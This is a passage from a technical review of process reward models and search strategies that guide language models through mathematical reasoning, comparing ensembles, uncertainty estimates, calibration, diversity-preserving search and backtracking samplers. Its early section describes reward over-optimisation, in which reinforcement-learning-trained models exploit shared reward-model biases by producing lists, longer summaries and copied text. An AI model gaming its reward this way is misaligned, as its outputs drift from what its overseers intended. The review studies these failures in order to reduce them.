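| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it could share their biases. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2 as a second judge. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices, but its judgements showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning than the T5 model's had. The researchers found that averaging the reward models' scores usually worked best or nearly best and that taking the minimum was generally worse, although cautious rules did slightly better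 with smaller models on the summaries.

Reinforcement learning also produced patterns that no ensemble prevented. In the chat task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. After training against an ensemble with separate pretraining, about half of the model's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. A penalty for disagreement between reward models cannot prevent these patterns, because the models give them similar scores.

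Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but poorly on text far from the training data. On such text, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues, the large reward model's scores defined quality. If that model favoured lists or long replies, they counted as improvements, so the experiment could not detect over-optimisation caused by the ensemble sharing those preferences.

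PRMs trained on the same labels can learn the same mistakes. The PRM that Xie and colleagues trained on ordinary completion labels scored the false step "481 is prime" far higher than their two PRMs trained on cleaned labels did. Five more PRMs trained on the ordinary labels with new seeds would probably overrate it too. Varying the kind of label across PRMs may therefore help more than adding seeds, though this one example doesn't prove it.

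### The price of correlated errors

If each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of *k* scores has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*].

With five models, this is 0.2σ² if the errors are independent and 0.6σ² if they correlate at 0.5. The difference matters a lot in the formula by Dalal and colleagues for the largest useful candidate pool. The table assumes that a right step is better than a wrong one by Δ = σ. The last column gives the chance that the only right step in a pool of 16 gets the highest score:

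| PRMs averaged | Error variance | Largest useful pool | Right step ranks first of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1.0σ² | 2.6 | 26% |
| Five, independent errors | 0.2σ² | 13 | 67% |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 3.3 | 35% |
| Unlimited number, correlation 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 3.7 | 39% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not predictions for real PRMs. They assume that errors follow the same bell curve for right and wrong steps, and even under that assumption the pool sizes are conservative. Still, the last row shows that adding PRMs beyond the fifth gains little once the errors are moderately correlated.

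An ensemble can even make the choice of step worse. When four of the 15 wrong steps contained a mistake that the PRM overrated by 2σ, the right step still came first about 4% of the time because of random errors. If five PRMs share that bias and their other errors are independent, averaging their scores lowers this to about 0.3%. Averaging reduces the random errors, so a step with the overrated mistake comes first more often.

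*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this for language models optimised against an ensemble of reward models. As the ensemble grows, the optimised model converges on what the average reward favours. Over-optimisation fades if that average is unbiased, but if the reward models share a bias, the optimised model converges on that bias instead.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for PRMs on long chains. Iyengar's finding that some wrong answers fool most language-model judges suggests ρ may not be small.

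### Uncertainty from inside one scorer

The closest thing to an ensemble in step-by-step search is a value model built by Yu, Li and Wang (2025), who had earlier documented the scaling flaws of this kind of search. In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, they gave the model ten components in its last layer. The components share the rest of the network, so they are much more alike than separately trained models.

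To keep some uncertain prefixes, the search used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible score at random for each prefix and favours the highest draw. A prefix with a modest average score but a wide spread therefore sometimes survives. With 16 solutions per problem on GSM8K, coverage was 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search. Ranking prefixes by their mean plus their spread did worse than the ordinary search. Yu and colleagues report that their sampling method was ineffective on the harder MATH problems.

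Giving uncertain prefixes a chance is the opposite of what Coste and colleagues did, but both approaches can make sense. When choosing a final answer, there is a good case for avoiding answers whose scores differ widely between scorers. In the middle of a search, discarding a prefix is permanent, and a correct but unusual step may get an uncertain score. But a bonus for uncertainty also favours the steps whose scores are most likely to be wrong, and the mean-plus-spread result suggests that this is a real drawback.

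In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) approximated an ensemble with a single PRM. They scored each step several times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. In one example, Math-Shepherd's PRM gave a wrong step 0.85 and a right step 0.76. The standard deviation across the repeated scores was about 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the right one, so subtracting one standard deviation from each score would rank the right step higher.

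Their search spends extra scoring passes on uncertain prefixes that could still compete, then gives more extensions to those with higher average scores, without subtracting anything from the scores. At equal total compute, it beat best-of-N and ordinary beam search on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The first seven passes gave most of the benefit of repeated scoring.

Song and colleagues also prove that losses from misjudged steps can grow in proportion to search depth when the search relies on one score, but only about as fast as the square root of depth when it averages the scores from enough passes. The number of passes must grow with depth. More importantly, the proof assumes that errors average out to zero across the different versions of the PRM, which rules out the shared mistakes that Eisenstein and colleagues encountered. Eisenstein and colleagues say that Monte Carlo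 dropout may also miss these mistakes.

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* tests a different method with the same name. A second model predicts which prefixes the PRM scores unreliably, and the search draws more candidates from them. The second model worked well on held-out data similar to its training data, but the full method only matched ordinary beam search on instruction-tuned models. On models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, it made results consistently worse as compute grew.

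The paper's explanation is that search leads to unfamiliar text, where both the uncertainty estimates and the PRM's scores fail. The search rule may also have contributed, because it enlarges the candidate pool where the PRM is least reliable. Dalal and colleagues' calculations imply that the pool should be smallest there.

### Training a PRM to report its own reliability

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains one PRM to give two numbers for each step. The mean μ estimates the success probability, and the concentration κ indicates how reliable that estimate is. Together they define a bell-like distribution between 0 and 1 (a Beta distribution) with a standard deviation of

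σ = √[μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)].

For a step with μ = 0.8, σ is 0.1 when κ is 15 and 0.2 when κ is 3. The training labels are counts, such as 12 successes in 16 completions, and the PRM is trained to assign high probability to the observed count rather than to match 12/16 exactly.

A solution's score is the average of μ − λσ over its steps. The method generates solutions in batches and stops when a cautious estimate for the leading solution exceeds an optimistic estimate for every other solution. Otherwise, it picks a promising solution other than the leader and cuts it before the first step that looks bad. If no step looks bad, it cuts before the most uncertain step. It then samples new continuations from the cut.

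The tests used problems with images and a budget of up to 16 solutions. On MathVerse, a fixed best-of-16 scored 44.5% with the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 as the PRM. The adaptive method scored 45.6% with a third fewer tokens, but 43.0% when it kept repairing solutions without stopping early. The paper suggests that the added candidates made it harder for an imperfect scorer to pick a correct solution. If so, this was a small case of over-optimisation that stopping early prevented.

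Replacing the learned reliability estimate with a cruder one from a standard PRM lowered accuracy to 44.3%. This also changed the PRM's scores, so the change in reliability estimate may not explain the whole drop.

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, instead sampled ten written critiques of each step from one language model acting as a judge. They combined the verdicts into a probability *p* that the step contains an error, and measured uncertainty by the entropy

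−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The uncertainty is highest when the critiques are evenly split and zero when they agree with full confidence. On 1,152 steps from PRM800K, uncertainty was higher for a step the judge got wrong than for one it got right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes uncertainty a useful but weak signal of error, and ten critiques from one model can all miss the same error. The solutions averaged 7.7 steps, and Ye and colleagues left using the measure in search to future work.

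### Calibration can weaken the search where selection is unnecessary

A PRM is well calibrated if its scores match actual success rates. When the seven-billion-parameter R1-Distill worked on AIME problems, the Qwen PRM's scores were off by about 51 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. Park and colleagues reduced the error to about 7 points by replacing the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability, and training it on completions. The 10% quantile serves as a cautious estimate, again from a single model.

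Calibration by itself need not change which prefix ranks highest. Its use here is to set the size of the search. If each continuation succeeds with probability *p*, then the number needed for a chance *C* of at least one success is

*N* = log(1 − *C*) / log(1 − *p*).

A 99% chance requires 7 continuations when *p* is 0.5 and 44 when *p* is 0.1, rounded up. Park and colleagues ran a beam search that kept eight prefixes and normally drew eight extensions from each. The adaptive version drew only as many as the formula required for the least promising prefix. Once the cautious estimate for that prefix reaches about 44%, the search draws one extension from each prefix. This leaves eight candidates for eight places, so the PRM discards none.

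The effect on the two reasoning models was large. The table includes Qwen2.5-Math, which writes conventional solutions, for comparison:

| Language model and problems | Best-of-64 | Beam search | Adaptive beam search | Share of beam search's generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 86.4% | 82.8% | 87.4% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, AIME 2024–25 | 26.7% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 45% |
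| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 82.4% | 70.2% | 85.4% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B, AIME 2024–25 | 18.3% | 13.3% | 30.0% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 85.4% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, AIME 2024–25 | 11.7% | 21.7% | 18.3% | 74% |

For both reasoning models, ordinary beam search did worse than best-of-64, but beam search with fewer candidates did better than best-of-64. For Qwen2.5-Math, drawing fewer candidates slightly lowered accuracy. One would expect these results if the PRM's selections were harming long, self-correcting solutions and helping conventional ones.

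Other explanations are possible. The retrained output layer changed the number of candidates, but it may also have ranked prefixes better. The AIME set has only 60 problems, and the seven-billion-parameter R1-Distill solved just 14% of them in a single attempt. That is low for this model, so a length limit may have cut many chains short. Running the same adaptive schedule with the original PRM's ranking would separate the effect of a smaller pool from the effect of better scores.

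An ensemble of separately trained PRMs would be practical to test in a similar search. Song and colleagues measured 571 milliseconds to write a 56-token step and 32 milliseconds to score it once. At those speeds, using five PRMs instead of one would add about 21% to the time per candidate, although five models need more memory and long prefixes take longer to score. Researchers could first run a test that needs less compute, scoring labelled steps from long chains with several PRMs to see how often they all overrate the same wrong step.

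## Can the search be made less dependent on the scores?

Besides using an ensemble to change the scores, one can change how the search uses them. The search can keep prefixes that differ from one another, choose partly at random, backtrack to earlier steps, or vote on the final answer. Keeping varied prefixes and voting have both beaten ordinary PRM-guided beam search on mathematics, usually by a few percentage points. The evidence for backtracking comes from tasks outside mathematics. All of these tests used short solutions, so they do not show whether any of the methods would help on long chains of thought.

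### Keeping prefixes that differ

In the 10101 example, beam search dropped the only good step because two false steps from the same prefix outscored it. Joo and Klabjan designed maximin search to prevent such losses. They assume that a PRM makes similar errors on similar prefixes. If so, keeping several similar prefixes is risky, because a PRM that overrates one probably overrates them all.

Maximin search chooses the set of *m* prefixes that maximises

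Σ *sᵢ* − *B* √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*).

The first sum is the total of the PRM's scores. The second is the total similarity *K* over all ordered pairs of prefixes in the set, including each prefix paired with itself. Similarity is 1 for identical prefixes and close to 0 for very different ones. *B* reflects how large the PRM's errors might be, and setting it to zero gives ordinary beam search.

Suppose the two false steps A1 and A3 have a similarity of 0.9, A1 and the good step B1 have a similarity of 0.2, and *B* is 0.5:

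| Pair kept | Total score | Penalty | Total less penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 and A3 | 1.62 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| A1 and B1 | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Maximin search keeps B1, even though its score is lower than A3's. It would do so for any *B* above 0.30.

The name comes from a worst-case argument. If the PRM's errors change smoothly from one prefix to the next and *B* limits their size, the penalty equals the largest total error the set could have. The formula then gives the lowest total quality the set could have, and the search maximises this minimum.

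Joo and Klabjan also prove that the penalty will break up a beam with no viable prefix if the beam's members are more similar to one another than to the best viable candidate, and that candidate misses the cutoff by a small enough margin. They prove only that some other set will beat the failed beam, not that the winning set will contain a viable prefix. With a beam width of one, the penalty is the same for every prefix, so it changes nothing.

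The method measures similarity by comparing the PRM's internal representations of the prefixes, and it scales the result to each pool so that a pair at the median distance always gets a similarity of 0.61. Even if every candidate in a pool contained the same mistake, the method would still treat half the pairs as fairly different.

The method builds a good set one prefix at a time, then swaps members as long as a swap improves the result. Checking every possible set would take far too long, since there are about 490 trillion ways to keep 16 of 64 candidates. With 16 candidates, the method added only 0.27% to the running time.

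The tests used two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with a Skywork PRM of 1.5 billion parameters. These are the results on MATH-500 when each method worked on 64 solutions in parallel:

| Method | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-64 | 65.8% | 76.8% |
| PRM-guided beam search | 66.4% | 76.6% |
| Maximin search | 70.2% | 78.8% |

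Maximin search solved 19 more problems than ordinary guided search with Phi-3.5-mini and 11 more with Qwen. It also beat best-of-64, which few guided searches have done at a matched budget of this size.

The abstract gives an average relative improvement of 17–35% over ordinary guided search. This figure depends heavily on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. With Qwen and 16 solutions, for example, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, which is a relative gain of 88% but means just two or three more problems solved.

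The results table does not support the headline range either. Averaged over the four benchmarks, its relative gains range from 3% to 28% depending on the model and budget, and its absolute gains range from 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The text also reports that Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on AIME 2024 with 64 solutions rose from 6.7% to 13.3%, but the table shows a rise from 7.8% to 8.9%.

Joo and Klabjan tested robustness by adding random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, while maximin search lost only 1.4%. The result is encouraging, but the noise was independent for each prefix, so the experiment does not test the assumption that similar prefixes share errors.

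The size of the penalty matters. On the same 100 problems, accuracy ranged from 71% to 78% across four fixed values of *B*, compared with 76% for ordinary guided search. The standard method instead estimates *B* from how much the PRM's scores vary within each solution, and it scored 79%.

### Choosing partly at random

Yu and colleagues found that in most failed searches, the value model had discarded every viable prefix from a pool that contained some. They tried two ways of relying on it less. The first chooses which prefixes to keep at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/*T*). A low temperature *T* strongly favours high scores, while a high one makes the choice almost uniform.

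They applied this rule to selections that kept 8 of 64 prefixes and measured how much more often a viable one survived. The last two rows cover MATH problems from difficulty levels that they had left out of training:

| Problems | *T* = 0.1 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | +1.6% | +2.0% | +1.6% |
| MATH | +2.8% | +5.4% | +6.1% |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +8.7% | +11.8% | +11.2% |
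| Level 5, unfamiliar | +5.3% | +10.3% | +11.2% |

At a temperature of 10, a prefix that scores 0.9 is only 8% more likely to be selected than one that scores 0.1, so the value model has little effect on the selection. This rule still kept a viable prefix more often than selecting the eight highest-scoring prefixes did.

This does not make the scores worthless, because the measure counts a selection as a success if even one viable prefix survives, which rewards variety. If 6 of 64 candidates are viable, eight random picks will include at least one viable candidate 57% of the time, while the eight highest-scoring candidates may be near-copies that all fail. A nearly random search would also lose the early lead that guided search has at small budgets. Yu and colleagues measured only the selections, not the accuracy of the final answers.

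Their second remedy has the language model finish each candidate once. The same value model then scores the finished solution, and the search combines that score with the prefix's own. Selection improved most, by 1.7% on MATH and 6.0% on the unfamiliar level 4 problems, when the search ignored the prefix's score. This fits the earlier finding that scores are more informative near the end of a solution. But the remedy takes a lot of computation. If solutions run to 20 steps, finishing every candidate at every step means writing about ten times as many steps.

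Particle methods select partial solutions at random throughout the search. They keep a fixed number of these, called particles, and extend each by one step. They then draw the next set at random with probabilities that depend on the scores, so a high-scoring particle may be copied several times and a low-scoring one will often disappear. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) developed a particle method for language models in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*. Rohatgi and colleagues cite it as evidence that sampling is a more robust way to use an imperfect PRM.

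In the 10101 example, a simple particle method might draw six survivors with replacement from the six extensions, choosing each extension with probability proportional to its score. B1 would survive 74% of the time, whereas beam search with a width of two always discards it.

Particle methods also lose variety over a long chain. Each round of resampling leaves some particles without descendants, even if all the scores are equal. With 25 particles and equal scores, it takes about 50 rounds on average for every survivor to descend from the same ancestor. After a few hundred steps, the survivors would therefore share most of their text, and an unrepaired error in the shared part would spoil them all.

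### Separate chains and a final vote

One way to preserve variety is to stop the chains from competing. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a PRM to guide each chain separately and then takes a majority vote. It uses two scores. *V* is the PRM's estimate of how likely the new step is to be correct, and *Q* is another model's estimate of how likely the chain is to reach the right answer from there. A step that only restates the problem can have a high *V* and a low *Q*.

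The method writes each step as follows:

1. The language model writes one candidate for the next step.
2. The method accepts it with probability *w* = (*VQ*)^α, where α sets how strongly the scores count.
3. After a rejection, the language model writes another candidate, up to a total of five.
4. If the method rejects all five, it draws one of them at random, with chances proportional to *w*/(1 − *w*).

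Suppose one step has *V* = 0.95 and *Q* = 0.90, and another has *V* = 0.95 and *Q* = 0.60. With α = 1, the method accepts the first 86% of the time and the second 57% of the time. With α = 10, those rates fall to 21% and 0.4%.

Setting α = 1 is justified because, if *V* and *Q* were exact, the method would produce nearly the same mix of solutions as writing a huge number and keeping only the right ones, without having to write all the wrong ones. The mix would be slightly distorted when the method rejects all five candidates.

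The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with the seven-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. To get *Q*, Fadeeva and colleagues retrained the last four layers of a copy of that PRM on completion labels. The average in the table covers MATH, OlympiadBench, and three sets of science, commonsense and logic questions:

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average of five | Tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
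| Single solution | 70.6% | 33.6% | 47.9% | 587 |
| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 76.5% | 38.7% | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Vote weighted by PRM, 25 solutions | 80.5% | 43.6% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
| Beam search using *V* | 77.4% | 38.5% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search using *V*, then a vote | 78.4% | 41.1% | 57.0% | 19,911 |
| Beam search using *Q*, then a vote | 79.0% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| Particle method | 78.7% | 42.4% | 57.5% | 15,045 |
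| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 1 | 80.1% | 43.3% | 59.5% | 10,138 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 81.1% | 45.0% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

Beam search using *V* had a lower average than a single unguided solution, despite generating over 30 times as much text. Taking a vote among its finished solutions, instead of returning the one with the highest score, raised the average by 11 points. Much of the damage therefore came from using the scores to choose the final solution.

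With α = 10, the new method had the best average, but its lead in mathematics was small. It beat the weighted vote, which does not guide the writing, by 0.6 points on MATH and 1.4 on OlympiadBench. Most of its advantage came from the other three benchmarks, where the PRM had to judge unfamiliar kinds of problem. Fadeeva and colleagues tried four values of α on these same questions, and 10 did best. With α = 1, the method matched the weighted vote while generating about a third less text.

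Randomness may not explain the gain. At α = 10 the rule strongly favours the better candidates, so each chain comes close to a greedy search among five options. The important difference from beam search may be that the five chains never compete, so one overrated step cannot displace the other chains. The particle method also chose at random, but its particles competed, and it did worse than beam search using *Q* with a vote.

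Using two separate scores helped only a little. With α = 10, the average was 61.8% using only *V*, 62.4% using only *Q* and 63.1% using both. Another test, on 100 problems per benchmark, increased the number of chains and candidates together from one to eight. On OlympiadBench, the performance of both kinds of beam search began to decline at around five of each, while Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency remained among the best methods at nearly every budget.

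### Going back to an earlier step

Beam search can fail even when its guidance is exact. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with a model that writes strings of 0s and 1s, all equally likely. For strings of 20 digits, the rewards in their example are:

- 1 if the string starts with 0 and its last ten digits are all 0
- 1/512 if the string starts with 1
- 0 otherwise

The search ranks each prefix by the exact average reward the model earns when it finishes that prefix unaided. Through the first ten digits, any prefix that starts with 0 is worth 1/1,024, because the last ten digits must all come out as 0. A prefix that starts with 1 is worth 1/512, so beam search discards everything that starts with 0 and earns 1/512, unless its beam is wider than 512. The width it needs doubles with every two extra digits, so for 40 digits it exceeds 524,000.

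Sampling each digit in proportion to the same values works far better. The first digit is 0 a third of the time, and sampling the remaining digits this way then produces a string with a reward of 1.

However, the example relies on partial credit, which a mathematics problem with one right answer does not give. In such a problem, the value of a prefix is its probability of success, which is an average over the possible next steps, so at least one of those steps must be as good as the average. If a search looked at every next step and had exact values, the value would never fall, and the search would finish with a right answer if any existed. In mathematics, the difficulty comes from inexact scores and from good steps that the language model never generates.

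Rohatgi and colleagues address inexact scores with a sampler called VGB, which at each move either deletes its latest step or adds a new one. The weight for deleting is the current prefix's score. The weight for adding each possible next step is that step's probability under the language model multiplied by the score of the prefix with that step added.

Exact scores make the two directions equally likely, because the current value equals the average of the next ones. If the current prefix is overrated, the balance shifts towards going back. Suppose the sampler has accepted the false step "481 is prime" with a score of 0.88, and the possible next steps score 0.20 on average. The chance of going back is

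0.88 / (0.88 + 0.20) ≈ 81%.

The sampler can thus go back when a low score comes one step late, which a method that only moves forwards cannot do. Greedy best-first search also returns to earlier steps, and it did very badly in the comparison by Cinquin and colleagues. Unlike the sampler, however, it always moves to the highest-scoring prefix in the tree, so it can get stuck on a single overrated one.

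#### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that the scores are never wrong by more than a factor of 1 + ε and that the finished text is checked exactly. The mix of finished outputs can then be made as close as desired to the ideal mix, however long the outputs are. Scoring errors slow the sampler but do not build up. After roughly *H*²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, where *H* is the number of steps in a solution, the sampler has a reasonable chance of being at a finished text. If it is not, it starts again.

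Both conditions are hard to meet in mathematics. Code with tests can be checked exactly, but the answer to a new math problem usually can't. A PRM can also easily be wrong by a large factor. If it gives 0.88 to a prefix with a 1% chance of success, the factor is 88, and its fourth power is about 60 million. That is a worst-case limit, and a real run might need far fewer moves.

Length would also be a problem, because *H*² is 160,000 for a chain of 400 steps, compared with 400 steps for writing the chain once. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that requires neither an exact final check nor a limit on each error. It guarantees only that the sampler does not make typical good outputs too rare, and the number of moves grows with the fifth power of length.

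The experiments used short texts:

- **Brackets:** The task was to complete balanced strings of 32 brackets. Across many settings, no competing method was both more accurate and more varied than VGB.
- **Test cases for code:** With a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, VGB matched the ideal mix of test-case lengths better than forward-only sampling. On two other measures the methods were about equal.
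- **Sentences without the letter *e*:** GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, found VGB's 32-token sentences more coherent than those of forward-only sampling.

These benefits mostly required extra computation. None of the tasks involved mathematical reasoning, and the main goal was to match a distribution rather than to find one right answer.

### Scores that withstand more selection

Better scores would let a search rely on them more safely. The conditional reward model by Zhang, Shan and colleagues is one attempt to provide them. It estimates the chance *h* that each step makes the first unrecoverable error, then multiplies the values of 1 − *h* over the steps so far.

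The model is trained to locate the first error in a solution. For a correct solution, training raises the final product of the (1 − *h*) values, which is the estimated probability that no step contains an error. For a wrong solution, training lowers this product and raises the probability that the first error came at the labelled step. If three steps have *h* values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, the probability that the first error came at the third step is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 51%. The probability that the solution has no error so far is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40, or 34%.

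Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested how much the location of the error matters by using it for only some of the training data. They kept the labels for right and wrong answers throughout. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500:

| Share of error locations used | Best-of-8 | Best-of-32 | Best-of-128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 25% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 52.0% |
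| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

With a scorer trained without error locations, results got steadily worse as candidates were added, whereas with one trained on all the locations, accuracy rose and then levelled off. Better labels therefore removed the over-optimisation, at least up to 128 candidates. Results with 8 candidates were a poor guide to this, because at that number the scorers trained on 25% and 50% of the locations both beat the one trained on all of them.

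At least one of the 128 solutions was correct on 90.2% of the problems, but even the full version failed to select an available correct answer on about a third of the problems. A standard PRM trained on the same data reached 54.6% accuracy, only two points less than the full version.

The score is particularly weak for long chains of thought because it is a product of factors that cannot exceed 1, so it can never rise. If the model gives a mistake an *h* of 0.60, the score stays at or below 0.40 even after a later step repairs the mistake. A repairable mistake should have a low *h*, because only unrecoverable errors count toward it, but the model had few repairs to learn from in its training data, which came from Math-Shepherd's short solutions. The score also shrinks with length, as any product of step scores does, which would put a long solution at a disadvantage against any shorter one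 that had already finished.

### How far do the results carry over?

The methods differ in what they have shown against independent sampling, which is the comparison that decides whether guidance is worth using:

| Method | Language models | Length of solutions | Gain over independent sampling on MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin search | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Phi-3.5-mini | At most 2,048 tokens | 2.0 and 4.4 points over best-of-64 |
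| Random selection | DeepSeekMath 7B | At most 2,000 tokens | Not measured |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 3 to 10.5 steps on average | 0.6 points over a weighted vote of 25 |
| VGB | Small models, up to 0.5B | 32 tokens in two of the tasks | Not measured |

The two measured gains have different baselines. A weighted vote is often harder to beat than best-of-N. Joo and Klabjan did not compare maximin search with any kind of majority vote, so its lead over a weighted vote might be smaller, or it might have no lead. Maximin search might also improve if it ended with a vote, as the beam searches by Fadeeva and colleagues did.

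None of these experiments used a model that writes long chains of thought. Maximin search would be the easiest to try on one, since it changes only the selection rule and adds almost nothing to the running time. VGB would be the hardest, because the number of moves it makes grows quadratically.

A gain on short solutions could shrink on long ones even if the method worked equally well at every step. Suppose an ordinary search has a 1% risk of losing its last viable prefix at each selection, a better method halves that risk, and the language model cannot recover from that loss. The better method would reduce the total risk from 26% to 14% over 30 selections, but only from 98% to 87% over 400.
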